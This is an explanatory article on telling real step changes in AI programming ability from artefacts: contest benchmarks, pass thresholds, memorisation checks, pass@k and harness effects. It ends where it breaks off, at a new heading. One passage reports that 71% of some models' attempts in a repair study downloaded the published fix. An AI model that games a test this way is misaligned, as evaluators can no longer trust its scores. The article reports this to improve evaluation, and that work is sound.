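The Japanese company Sakana AI worked with AtCoder to build ALE-Bench, a collection of 40 problems from AtCoder's heuristic contests. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* gives an example in which the program selects 50 of 1,000 food orders and plans a short delivery route. There are about 10²⁰⁰ possibilities, so contestants look for good routes with methods such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and keeps the ones that improve it. It also accepts some changes that make the solution worse, especially early on, so that the search does not get stuck.

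Raw points from two such problems can't be compared directly, because one problem may award millions of points and another trillions. Percentages can also mislead. Suppose the top hundred contestants on one problem all score within 2% of one another, while on another the winner has twice as many points as the runner-up. A 5% improvement could move a program ahead of all hundred on the first problem but ahead of nobody on the second.

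ALE-Bench works out where a program would have ranked among the human contestants. According to Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench*, the benchmark converts that rank into a performance value, similar to a rating, which runs from 0 to about 3500 and can be averaged over problems. In Sakana AI's 2025 tests, ordinary models that refined their programs for four hours performed at about the level of the top 50% of humans. ALE-Agent, a harness that Sakana AI built around Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached the top 6.8%.

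ALE-Agent also entered live contests, coming 21st out of more than 1,000 in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 047 in May 2025. On 14 December 2025 a newer version won Contest 058, ahead of 804 humans, according to Sakana AI. Contestants had four hours to write a program that plans investments in apple-making machines, machines that build those machines, and so on. ALE-Agent made nearly 4,800 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, costing about $1,300 in total.

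Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models. The intended solution was to compare many overall investment plans quickly and then refine the best ones. ALE-Agent instead used simulated annealing, with some changes large enough to rebuild much of the plan at once. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, said this seemed to have given it the advantage. Nochide thought humans were still better at the greedy part of the solution, but he was impressed by the method ALE-Agent had found through many trials.

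After this win, ALE-Agent's rating over all its contests was 2592, equivalent to 66th place among active users. The rating is a better measure of how well it usually did, since the win came on one problem that suited it. Unlike a rank, a rating also accounts for the strength of the other contestants. For example, coming second among the 12 finalists at AtCoder's World Tour Finals is harder than coming second in an open contest.

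OpenAI's system came second in the 2025 heuristic final. It worked without human help for ten hours and led for most of the contest before Psyho overtook it. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Psyho and 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI, a margin of about 9.5%.

The 2026 final again had a single problem, but contestants had two days to work on it. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) required them to wait at least five minutes between submissions, which prevented an AI system from using the provisional ranking to test thousands of programs. According to Understanding AI, the organisers chose a problem designed to help humans succeed, yet OpenAI won clearly and also won the algorithm final the next day.

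OpenAI moved up only one place between the two finals. But rank doesn't show how far ahead the winner is, and a rating based on human contestants becomes uninformative once a system beats all of them. Psyho suggested another measure, the extra time humans would have needed to match OpenAI's score. He guessed at least a few more days but stressed that this was hard to predict. An evaluator could test the guess by paying some of the finalists to keep working on the problem and recording how their scores rise.

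### When a pass mark creates a step and a graded score hides one

A small improvement in speed can cause a large rise in the score if many results are close to the pass mark. GSO counts a task as solved when a model achieves at least 95% of the human speed-up and passes the correctness tests. If the human made a program five times faster, a model that makes it 4.7 times faster fails and one that makes it 4.8 times faster passes. If every task were like this, that 2% improvement would raise the score from 0% to 100%. GSO also publishes results for other pass marks, so readers can see whether a gain depends on the 95% threshold.

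Requiring several conditions at once has a similar effect. Suppose a program must meet ten independent conditions to pass. A model that meets each one 80% of the time passes 11% of its tasks, while a successor that meets each one 95% of the time passes 60%.

Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a demanding rule of this sort in *FrontierCS 2*. In most of the 48 tasks, they delete the main contribution of a published paper from its authors' code, and an agent has to write a replacement that beats the original on every measure and every hidden workload. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs in October 2026, and the other 11 agents each passed fewer than half. Most runs that beat the human code's overall score still failed. On a video-generation task, GPT-6 Astra's program was faster than the original on every clip and more accurate on average, but it failed because of the image quality in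 two clips.

A pass mark that is too low hides differences in solution quality. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* scores each result only by whether the judge accepted the program. The best models, including GPT-5.2, score between 99.5% and 100% on this measure, so a model with far better solutions could hardly score higher.

Graded scores can hide a step when they compress results at the top of the scale. "Square Packing", another FrontierCS problem, asks for the smallest square that holds a given number of unit squares. Matching the reference solution, which for up to 100 squares is the best human packing, earns 95 points. A program that beats the reference can earn at most five more points, even if no mathematician knew of its packing. "Treasure Packing" gives no extra points for beating the expert.

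A score may also fail to reflect an unusually good idea. In one FrontierCS 2 task, agents had to reduce the data sent when a user looks up a database entry without revealing which one. Muse Wonder 1.0 borrowed a method that disk arrays use to recover lost data, and cut the data sent per lookup by far more than any other successful agent. It passed, as the others did, but scored slightly lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, which cut the data much less. The benchmark's developers discovered the idea only when they read the agents' code.

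## Did the model recall a solution or find one?

A model can produce a correct, fast program by recalling it from training. Recall is useful, and human contestants depend on it too. But a model that has only stored more answers will do no better on new problems, so an evaluator needs to know how much the solved tasks resembled the training data.

| How new the task is | Example | What memory could supply |
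|---|---|---|
| The same problem was in the training data | "Distinct Numbers", whose solution is online | The whole program |
| A close variant | Count the values that occur exactly once | The program, with a small change |
| A new problem of a familiar kind | A new Codeforces problem that needs dynamic programming | The technique, but not the observation that makes it fast enough |
| An unfamiliar kind of problem | A graph problem generated from a logical formula | General principles from textbooks |
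| A result nobody had | A faster algorithm for a problem on which researchers had been stuck for decades | Earlier research to build on |

### Checks for recall

The usual check is to sort problems by release date. A model cannot have memorised a problem that first appeared after its training cut-off, the date its training data ends. If it does much better on problems from before the cut-off than on later ones, memorisation may be the reason. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) credits LiveCodeBench, an earlier benchmark, with showing that memorisation had inflated leading models' scores on old LeetCode and Codeforces problems.

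The later problems may also be harder. Nvidia's two sets of LiveCodeBench Pro problems fall roughly on either side of o4-mini's release in April 2025. On medium problems, o4-mini scored 22 points lower on the later set. Training data normally ends months before a model's release, so o4-mini had probably seen few problems from either set, and contamination probably doesn't explain the fall.

Six models in that comparison, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out after July 2025, so both sets were already public. Their scores also fell, by 5 to 24 points, with an average of 12. Harder problems therefore probably explain at least half of o4-mini's fall. The remaining 10 points are weak evidence of contamination, because the six falls vary so much and each set has only about 60 medium problems.

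Even a clear cut-off date doesn't rule out recall, since a new contest problem may closely resemble an old one. A similarity search looks for such cases. The simplest version searches the training data for long runs of words from the problem statement, which finds copies but misses rewordings. Another version compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This catches more rewordings, though it can also match two problems that share a story but need different algorithms. Only the developer can run either search on a closed model's training data.

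Evaluators without that access can rewrite the problem statement. For example, "Distinct Numbers" could become a question about how many different people visited a museum, given the badge number recorded at each entry. If a model solves the original but fails the new version, it was probably relying on the wording. If it solves both, it may still have recognised the task and remembered the program.

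A stricter test changes the task so that the remembered answer is wrong. In "Distinct Numbers", the program counts the different values in a list. In a variant, it could count only the values that occur exactly once. For the list 2, 3, 2, 2, 3, the original answer is 2 and the variant's is 0, so a model that reproduces the remembered program prints 2 and fails. The evaluator has to write new test cases for the variant and check that it is about as hard as the original. If a newer model leads an older one by 20 points on the originals but by only 5 on equally hard variants, most of its lead on the originals may come from recall.

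Blocking web access prevents a model from looking up a solution during the test. It does not stop the model from recalling one it learned in training, so the other checks are still needed.

### What happens to an old failure

People often demonstrate a step change by giving a new model a problem that its predecessor failed. By then, solutions are usually online, and researchers may have published an analysis of why models got it wrong. The new model may have trained on this material, which the old one did not have.

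Fresh contest problems remove the advantage of having seen published solutions, but they may differ in difficulty from the problems the old model failed. An evaluator can therefore test both models on those failed problems and on fresh ones with similar ratings. If the new model does better on both sets, the gain is unlikely to come from published solutions.

### FormulaOne: familiar methods, unfamiliar problems

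Even when contest problems are new, models have been trained on thousands of similar ones. FormulaOne, a benchmark from the AI company AAI, instead uses problems of a kind contests rarely set. Its leaderboard divides them into three tiers: Shallow and Deeper, which range from moderate to challenging, and Deepest, which is research-level.

Each problem concerns a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges), and each vertex has a weight. The program has to add up the weights of all the sets of vertices that have a certain property. The developers express the property in monadic second-order logic, a formal language for statements about vertices and sets of vertices. For example, a set is a dominating set if every vertex outside it has a neighbour in it. Software turns each formula into a problem statement, tests and a brute-force verifier, so the supply of new problems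 is practically unlimited.

A graph with 100 vertices has about 10³⁰ sets of vertices, far too many to check one by one. But a theorem that Bruno Courcelle published in 1990 guarantees a fast algorithm for any such property if the graph is similar enough to a tree. The algorithm uses dynamic programming, moving a small window across the graph and grouping the partial sets that look the same from inside it.

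Ignoring weights, a path of three vertices, a–b–c, has five dominating sets. The program's window first contains a and b, which gives four partial sets: the empty set, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. Before a leaves the window, the program discards the empty set, because a has no chosen neighbour and can't gain one later. It then records only that two of the remaining sets include b and that one leaves b out but includes a neighbour of b. When c enters, each of the two sets with b can include c or leave it out, which makes four dominating sets. The set without b must include c, which makes the fifth.

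Each vertex in the window is chosen, has a chosen neighbour, or still needs one. A window of five vertices therefore produces at most 3⁵ = 243 groups, however large the graph is.

Other properties require much more bookkeeping. Suppose the sets must be connected and have at least four vertices. The program must not discard a set that is in two pieces, since a later vertex may join them. It must stop counting vertices at four, or the running time will grow with the cube of the graph's size. It must also record when a finished piece has left the window, because nothing can join that piece after that. Leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5, made mistakes of these kinds.

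Mathematical insight also helps with some problems. In one, the program must find sets of vertices that contain no four-vertex path without shortcuts and that can be split into two groups with no edges inside either group. Tracking the two conditions separately takes a lot of memory. But when the first condition holds, the second is equivalent to having no triangles, and every triangle appears whole in some window, so a program can check the second condition with almost no extra memory or computation.

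The developers gave the models a lot of help. Their software read the input and moved the window, so a model had to write only five functions, such as the one that runs when a vertex enters the window. The prompt explained the method and included three solved examples. Time limits were up to 100 times the expected running time. The tests compared answers with brute force on small graphs and checked that moving the window across the same large graph in different ways gave the same answer.

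In July 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved one of the 120 hard problems, or 0.8%, with ten attempts per problem. o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing power, also solved one, with a single attempt per problem. Grok 4 Heavy solved none, although it was the only model with web access. All four did much better on 100 easier problems.

A few months earlier, OpenAI had placed an early o3 above 99.8% of Codeforces contestants. Its contest ability evidently carried over poorly to this kind of problem, though the Codeforces result also depended on choosing among more than a thousand programs per problem. The models are unlikely to have failed for lack of knowledge, because the method is in textbooks and in the prompt. More probably, they could not keep track of every case. One missed case makes the total wrong, so tracking cases slightly more reliably could raise the score sharply,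 as on any task where many conditions must all be met.

No FormulaOne scores for 2026 models appear to be public, so the 0.8% is a historical result and not evidence of a current limit. A new test should use new problems, because the developers released the full set and published a complete algorithm for one of the most intricate. With their generator, an evaluator could easily produce another 120 problems from similar formulas and run o3 and a current model on them under the same conditions.

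### Finding the algorithm and writing the program

A higher score on new problems can come from better ideas or from more reliable programming. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) separated these abilities using editorials, the explanations that problem-setters publish after a contest. The study tested 19 models in three ways: they wrote C++ code directly from the problem statement, wrote their own editorial and then the code, or received an expert's editorial and only had to turn it into code.

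The 83 problems come from regional ICPC contests and university exams between 2017 and 2025 and include the full official tests. None are on the major contest sites, which lowers the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it, since some problem statements may be online elsewhere.

| Model | Code only | With its own editorial | With an expert's editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
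| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |

GPT-5 solved 56 problems by itself and 69 when given an expert's editorial. Roughly half of its 27 failures therefore came from not finding the right algorithm. In the other half, it could not write a working program even from a correct explanation. On the hardest third of the problems, it solved 11 of 29 by itself and 18 with the editorial.

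The table also shows that a large part of the progress between models was in turning a known idea into a correct and fast program. When the models are given an expert's editorial, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 grows from 60 points to 70, and the gap between o3 and GPT-5 grows from 16 points to 19. If GPT-5 were better only at finding algorithms, the editorial would close these gaps.

An editorial does not completely separate the idea from the program. It leaves out details that an expert reader can fill in, so following one also takes some algorithmic skill. DeepSeek R1 did slightly better with its own editorials than with the experts', perhaps because writing one gave it an extra round of thinking. Writing an editorial first lowered o3's score. Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that a model may commit to a flawed plan once it has written the plan down.

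An IOI medallist read 22 editorials by GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, without knowing which model wrote each one, to see what was wrong with the plans. Only one contained a serious misreading of the problem, which added a condition that was not in the statement. The models usually interpreted the task correctly and then made mistakes in the algorithm or the code.

### Failures by algorithm type and difficulty

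A gain might also be limited to certain algorithms. Jha and Jha tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026, on 315 Codeforces problems, 15 for each combination of seven algorithm types and three difficulty levels. For each problem, the models wrote a plan and a proof, then got one attempt at a solution in Python.

| Difficulty rating | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
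| 800–1400 | 61.9% | 91.4% |
| 1401–1900 | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| 1901–3500 | 9.5% | 28.6% |

Difficulty mattered much more than the type of algorithm. Claude's scores on the seven types ranged from 60.0% to 68.9%, a difference of four problems out of 45. Claude beat GPT-4o on every type, and its largest lead was 35.5 points, on greedy problems. With so few problems of each type, the exact order of the types means little. At the hardest level, Claude solved three of the 15 dynamic programming problems and seven of the 15 graph problems, while GPT-4o solved no dynamic programming problems and two graph problems.

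Claude's lead over GPT-4o grew from 16 points to 27 when the prompt required a plan and a proof before the code. Claude rose slightly, from 62.2% to 63.5%, while GPT-4o fell from 46.0% to 36.8%. Claude's syntax errors also rose, from 9 to 31. Jha and Jha attribute the errors to poor formatting, but each answer was limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and a long proof may have left too little room for the program.

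The study used at most three public tests per problem. In CodeContests, the source of the problems, these are normally the small examples from the problem statement. Only one failed program exceeded the time limit, but such small inputs rarely expose a slow algorithm. Some of the accepted programs would probably fail the full tests.

All the problems were public before either model's training cut-off. The models still failed most of the hard ones, so a model cannot always reproduce the solution to a problem in its training data. Both models might have recalled or worked out more solutions with longer answers and more thinking.

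### Results that nobody had

A model cannot have memorised an algorithm that did not exist when it was trained. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents faster algorithms for two problems that had resisted substantial improvement for decades. Claude, running as an internal research model at Anthropic, found the central algorithm.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, scans the rest from both ends for two that cancel it, which takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the classic methods take about n³ steps. Many researchers had assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and had used these assumptions to argue that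 other problems were hard too. The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

Both problems reduce to one about a network with two large groups of points and a small group between them. For certain pairs of outer points, the algorithm must decide whether they share a neighbour in the middle group. This amounts to multiplying two long, thin matrices when only some entries of the result matter. Ordinary fast multiplication calculates every entry. Claude's algorithm follows Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which repeatedly splits the multiplication into smaller ones, but skips any that don't contribute to a required entry.

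It was not obvious that this would save much time, because each entry depends on many branches. The algorithm works because Coppersmith's method uses an identity, discovered by Arnold Schönhage, that lets many entries share nearly all of their branches. The two researchers had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. The components were therefore already in the literature, but the successful combination was new even to leading specialists. Claude later verified the main results in Lean.

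The proof is the only evidence that the algorithm is better, because no online judge could have detected the improvement. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6% smaller than n², and n would need about 376 digits for the difference to reach a factor of two. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also describe the constant factors as enormous, so the new program would be far slower than the textbook one on any realistic input.

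Matrix multiplication is a second case, and progress on it can be measured by the exponent in the number of steps required. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the method taught in school takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and later work brought it down to 2.371339. In August 2026, a team including Alman and Vassilevska Williams reached 2.371177 using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms. In October, OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large as the one in August.

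According to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), the earlier records refined an approach based on an identity by Coppersmith and Winograd, while OpenAI's proof started from identities for multiplying polynomials. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which looks for new techniques in OpenAI's October results, classes the argument as new for a bound of this kind. The proof did not give an explicit algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* supplied one that same month, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extended the result to other number systems.

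*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page preprint putting the exponent of matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4, along with a partial machine-checked proof. If the whole proof holds, the old conjecture that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write them down is false, and no later model can improve the exponent.

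These discoveries are strong evidence that models can find algorithms that were not in their training data, but they don't show how often a model succeeds. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that an Anthropic employee was using the model on open problems in cryptography, and that the successful session produced 16 million tokens without human input. They do not report how many other problems or sessions there were, so the success rate could be one in five or one in 5,000. At the AtCoder final, by contrast, spectators could see how the system did on all five problems.

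The 3SUM session would also have been awkward to score, because a grader who checked only the assigned task might have recorded a failure. The employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a fast algorithm for that problem.

The same problem is no longer a valid test for models trained on data from after October 2026, because the paper explains the solution and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared in the same month. Anthropic could still give the original cryptography task to several models with earlier cut-offs, without web access and with the same 16-million-token budget, and publish the result of every session.

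## Is the gain in the model or in the attempts and tools it was given?

A model's budget matters on contest problems as well as research problems. On one Codeforces problem rated 3000, only three of o3's 1,162 programs were correct. Anyone who asked o3 for a single program would almost certainly have recorded a failure, and might have called a later model's success a step change.

### How extra attempts change a score

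Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate pass@k. The evaluator collects n attempts (at least k of them), counts the c correct ones, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k attempts drawn at random include no correct program.

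For the o3 problem, n is 1,162 and c is 3. A draw of k programs misses all three correct ones only if they are among the 1,162 − k left over, so

pass@k = 1 − (1162 − k)(1161 − k)(1160 − k) / (1162 × 1161 × 1160)

This gives 0.3% for one attempt, 2.6% for ten, 24% for a hundred and 99.7% for a thousand. A model that fails a task on one attempt may therefore already be able to solve it with more attempts.

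Calculating pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of correct attempts, gives too low a figure when there are few attempts. If a model succeeds one time in ten, its true pass@10 is 65%, but evaluators who each collected ten attempts and used this formula would get 49% on average. With 1,162 attempts the formula is nearly right, giving 23% for k = 100.

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k measures the best of k attempts, as picked by an oracle that knows the tests. Without an oracle, the harness has to choose. In their 2021 experiments on simple Python tasks, one model solved 37.7% with a single program. With 100 programs per task, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to pick the best one and 44.5% when the model's own confidence was used. OpenAI's harness for o3 also failed to pick some correct programs. For the problem rated 3000, its scoring function selected none of the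 three correct programs. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* lists five more such problems, so o3 had written a correct program for 79 of the 102 problems but got credit for 73.

A rise in pass@1 can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or only that it more often produces solutions it could already write. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the originals overtook them when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and finds gains at every k when the reasoning must also be correct.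 The objection is weaker for programming, because a lucky guess will seldom pass dozens of hidden tests, though it can match a single number. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a reasonable check, giving both models the same large number of attempts to see whether the new one solves problems that the old one never did.

### One model, three scores at IOI 2024

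OpenAI's o1-ioi entered the 2024 IOI under the same limits as the human contestants. Its harness worked in five steps.

1. OpenAI split each task into its subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. o1-ioi also wrote programs that generate random inputs and validators that check them. OpenAI kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 per subtask.
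3. Clustering grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on all 256 inputs.
4. Reranking scored each program with a learned function and took points off for errors on the generated inputs or the public examples. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it.
5. The harness submitted the top program from the top cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest, and stopped work on a subtask once it was solved. For harder subtasks, it discarded programs that disagreed with a solution already accepted on an easier one.

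OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six tasks with a much simpler harness.

| Model | Programs written | Choice of submissions | Submissions per task | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | Random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | Clustering and reranking | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | None | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 1,024 per task | The 50 with the most thinking | 50 | 395.64 |

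Better selection added 57 points to o1-ioi's score. Lifting the submission limit added another 149, which moved the same model from the middle of the field to just above the gold threshold of about 360.

o3 scored 183 points more than o1-ioi under the same submission limit, although it wrote far fewer programs. Most of this gain is probably in the model, since the harness had become simpler. But o1-ioi had already written programs worth 362 points. Much of o3's advantage was therefore that it wrote correct programs often enough for 50 submissions to include them. Running o3 through o1-ioi's harness, and o1-ioi through o3's, would have settled how much each contributed.

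The method of selecting programs to submit affects other models' scores too. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had the open model gpt-oss-120b write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the IOI 2025 tasks. From the same pool of programs, submitting 50 per task at random earned 300 points, submitting those with the longest reasoning earned 277, and using the team's own method, GenCluster, earned 447, enough for gold. GenCluster groups programs by their outputs, as OpenAI did, and then holds a tournament in which the model compares programs from two clusters and picks the better one.

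### Nvidia's systems and IOI 2026

In 2026 an Nvidia team changed both the model and the harness, and measured most of the changes separately. Its starting model, the small Nemotron-3-Nano, scored 130 points on the IOI 2025 tasks with one program per task. Training on 1.2 million worked solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised this to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291. The team had removed the IOI 2025 tasks from the training problems.

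A harness called GenCorrect then raised the trained model's score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs per task, and the harness submits ten that differ widely. The judge returns a score for each subtask. In the next round, the model receives some of the earlier programs with their scores and works on an unsolved subtask. The five rounds use all 50 submissions that the IOI allows. The average score was 361 after the first round, so feedback and further attempts added 107 points.

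The harness also changed which of two models scored higher. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, scored 304 with one program per task, only 13 points more than the small one. After one round of GenCorrect the larger model was 17 points behind, and after five rounds it was 34 points ahead, at 502. An evaluator could report either model as the better one by choosing how many rounds to run.

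For IOI 2026, Nvidia retrained the larger model on solutions by another model, GLM-5.2, and expanded the last round to 1,000 programs per task. In that round the model also wrote test inputs and a scoring script, which the harness used to choose the final ten submissions. The system ran during the contest, without internet access, and earned 535.4 points, more than any human contestant. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official ranking.

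Nvidia used up to 760 GPUs and even made the model worse to get more attempts. Storing the parameters at lower precision, along with other changes to how the model ran, reduced its single-program score on the 2025 tasks from 59.4% of the points to 52.8% but let it write 3.7 times as fast. This was apparently worthwhile for a system that can write hundreds of programs and choose among them, although a test with one program per task would have shown only the lower score.

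After the contest, Nvidia ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the 2026 tasks. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The special preparations for the live run therefore made no clear difference. At least one of the five runs scored slightly below the best human.

Differences between harnesses also make published scores hard to compare. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that the model of that name scored 439 points on the IOI 2025 tasks in its developers' harness. Ficek and colleagues tested the same model with one program per task, and it earned 37.2% of the points, or about 223.

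### Stellar Colosseum

Google's Stellar Colosseum is a harness for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which its developers also tried on programming contests. Copies of a model propose strategies, look for flaws in them and combine those that survive. Once a strategy is concrete enough, the harness divides it into smaller problems and records their dependencies. For one Codeforces problem, it made four mathematical and algorithmic subproblems and a fifth for writing the C++ program. The harness then compiles the program, runs it on the public examples and on inputs the model generated, and sends any failures back for revision.

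*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) tested the harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 222 Codeforces problems from April to October 2025, all with estimated difficulties above 1500. The harness solved 218. The baseline, which solved 213, was the same harness without the ability to run code, not Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself. The five extra problems therefore measure the benefit of adding code execution to the rest of the harness, but the comparison does not show what the rest of the harness added.

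The five problems also raised the system's estimated rating from 3918 to 4263. This looks like a much larger improvement because the rating of a system that solves nearly everything depends on the few problems it fails, and failures fell from nine to four.

Lin and colleagues did test the model by itself on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from theoretical computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of them directly and 54.0% in the Colosseum harness. The newer GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68.0% without the harness. The harness's gain of about 24 points is large, but it came with a much larger budget. Before Colosseum writes a proof, it generates 32 candidate strategies and combines them in another 30 steps, with separate checks for flaws. A fairer baseline would give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same number of tokens to write many independent proofs and a simple rule for choosing one.

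### Comparing both models in both harnesses

Evaluators can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness by running the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses. Ficek and colleagues come close to this design in their results for the small Nvidia model. They treat the number of programs as the harness and count the best score on each subtask.

| IOI 2025 score | 1 program per task | 200 programs per task |
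|---|---|---|
| Before training | 130 | 272 |
| After training | 291 | 461 |

Training added 161 points with one program and 189 with 200 programs. Extra programs added 142 points before training and 170 after it. The full rise from 130 to 461 is 331 points. Training alone accounts for 161 of these and extra programs alone for 142, while the remaining 28 appear only when both change. If a developer published only the 130 and the 461, roughly half of the reported gain would have come from the model.

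The table also gives some evidence that the model learned to solve new tasks. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the untrained model should have started to catch up at 200 attempts, but the gap widened. Most of the improvement came from the stronger model's worked solutions. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the untrained model raised its single-program score only from 21.7% to 24.9%.

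A full version of the design would also equalise submissions, tokens and cost, but it is impossible to equalise all three at once. On the IOI 2025 tasks, GLM-5.2 wrote about 86,000 tokens per solution and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 120,000, so an equal token budget allows 1.4 times as many attempts for GLM-5.2. Prices per token also differ. The practical solution is to fix the number of submissions, plot each model's score against tokens and again against dollars, and compare the models at the same point on each plot. *MedicalHarness* (2026) adds that the context window, the time limit and the software that runs the model should stay the same when the harness changes.

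Evaluators should also repeat each run without changing anything. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, had seven models repair real software in three commercial or open coding harnesses. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of the hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Evaluators also need to control web access. In early runs that allowed it, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix, so Liu and Han discarded those runs.

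Their data include an old and a new model in several harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 19 in the harness OpenCode, and its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 27 in each of two runs. In mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler harness, the old model solved 22, and the new one solved 21 in one run and 20 in another. A company that tested in only one of these harnesses could have found a large improvement or none, depending on which it chose. The old model had only one run in each harness, so part of the difference may be chance.

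#### Comparisons on contest problems

No published comparison on contest problems appears to meet every condition. The Nvidia table compares models using the same number of programs but not the same number of tokens, and its 200 programs exceed the IOI's limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI's IOI 2024 experiment uses the same number of submissions for both models but does not run them in the same harness. The OpenAI systems that won the 2025 ICPC and 2026 AtCoder finals provide only one of the four results, for a new model in a new harness.

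*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for three of the four combinations of model and harness on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. GPT-4.1 solved 25.4% of the problems at a total cost of $197 in a general-purpose harness, and 45.0% for $28 in a harness made for these problems. GPT-5 solved 69.7% for $64 in the specialised harness. Moving GPT-4.1 to the specialised harness therefore gained almost 20 points and saved money, and then replacing it with GPT-5 gained about 25 more at a little over twice the cost. GPT-5 has no result in the general-purpose harness, so it is unclear whether it needs the specialised one as much as GPT-4.1 does.

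*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compares two models on 19 recent contest problems, running each in its developer's harness and in a neutral one called deepagents. The models are rivals rather than an older and a newer version. GPT-5.5 solved every problem in both harnesses, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 84.2% in Anthropic's harness and 60.5% in deepagents. GPT-5.5's lead was therefore about 16 points when each model used its developer's harness and about 40 when both used deepagents. Claude's two scores differ by nine of 38 runs, and Arjmandi decided to analyze contest problems separately only after seeing the data. Runs in deepagents also reached the 20-minute limit far more often, so a longer limit might have narrowed the difference.

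Matching token use would matter in most such studies. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which has models build AI applications, warns that Anthropic's harness used 1.5 to 3 times as many tokens as the benchmark's own harness, so a higher score may come partly from the extra tokens. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

Liu and Han's small average differences are consistent with the large effects at the IOI. The harnesses they compared use different tools and instructions but each make one attempt at a repair, whereas GenCluster and GenCorrect write hundreds or thousands of programs and can submit up to 50 of them. The number of attempts and the quality of selection are therefore the most important parts of the harness to match when comparing contest results.

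### Are harness gains real gains?

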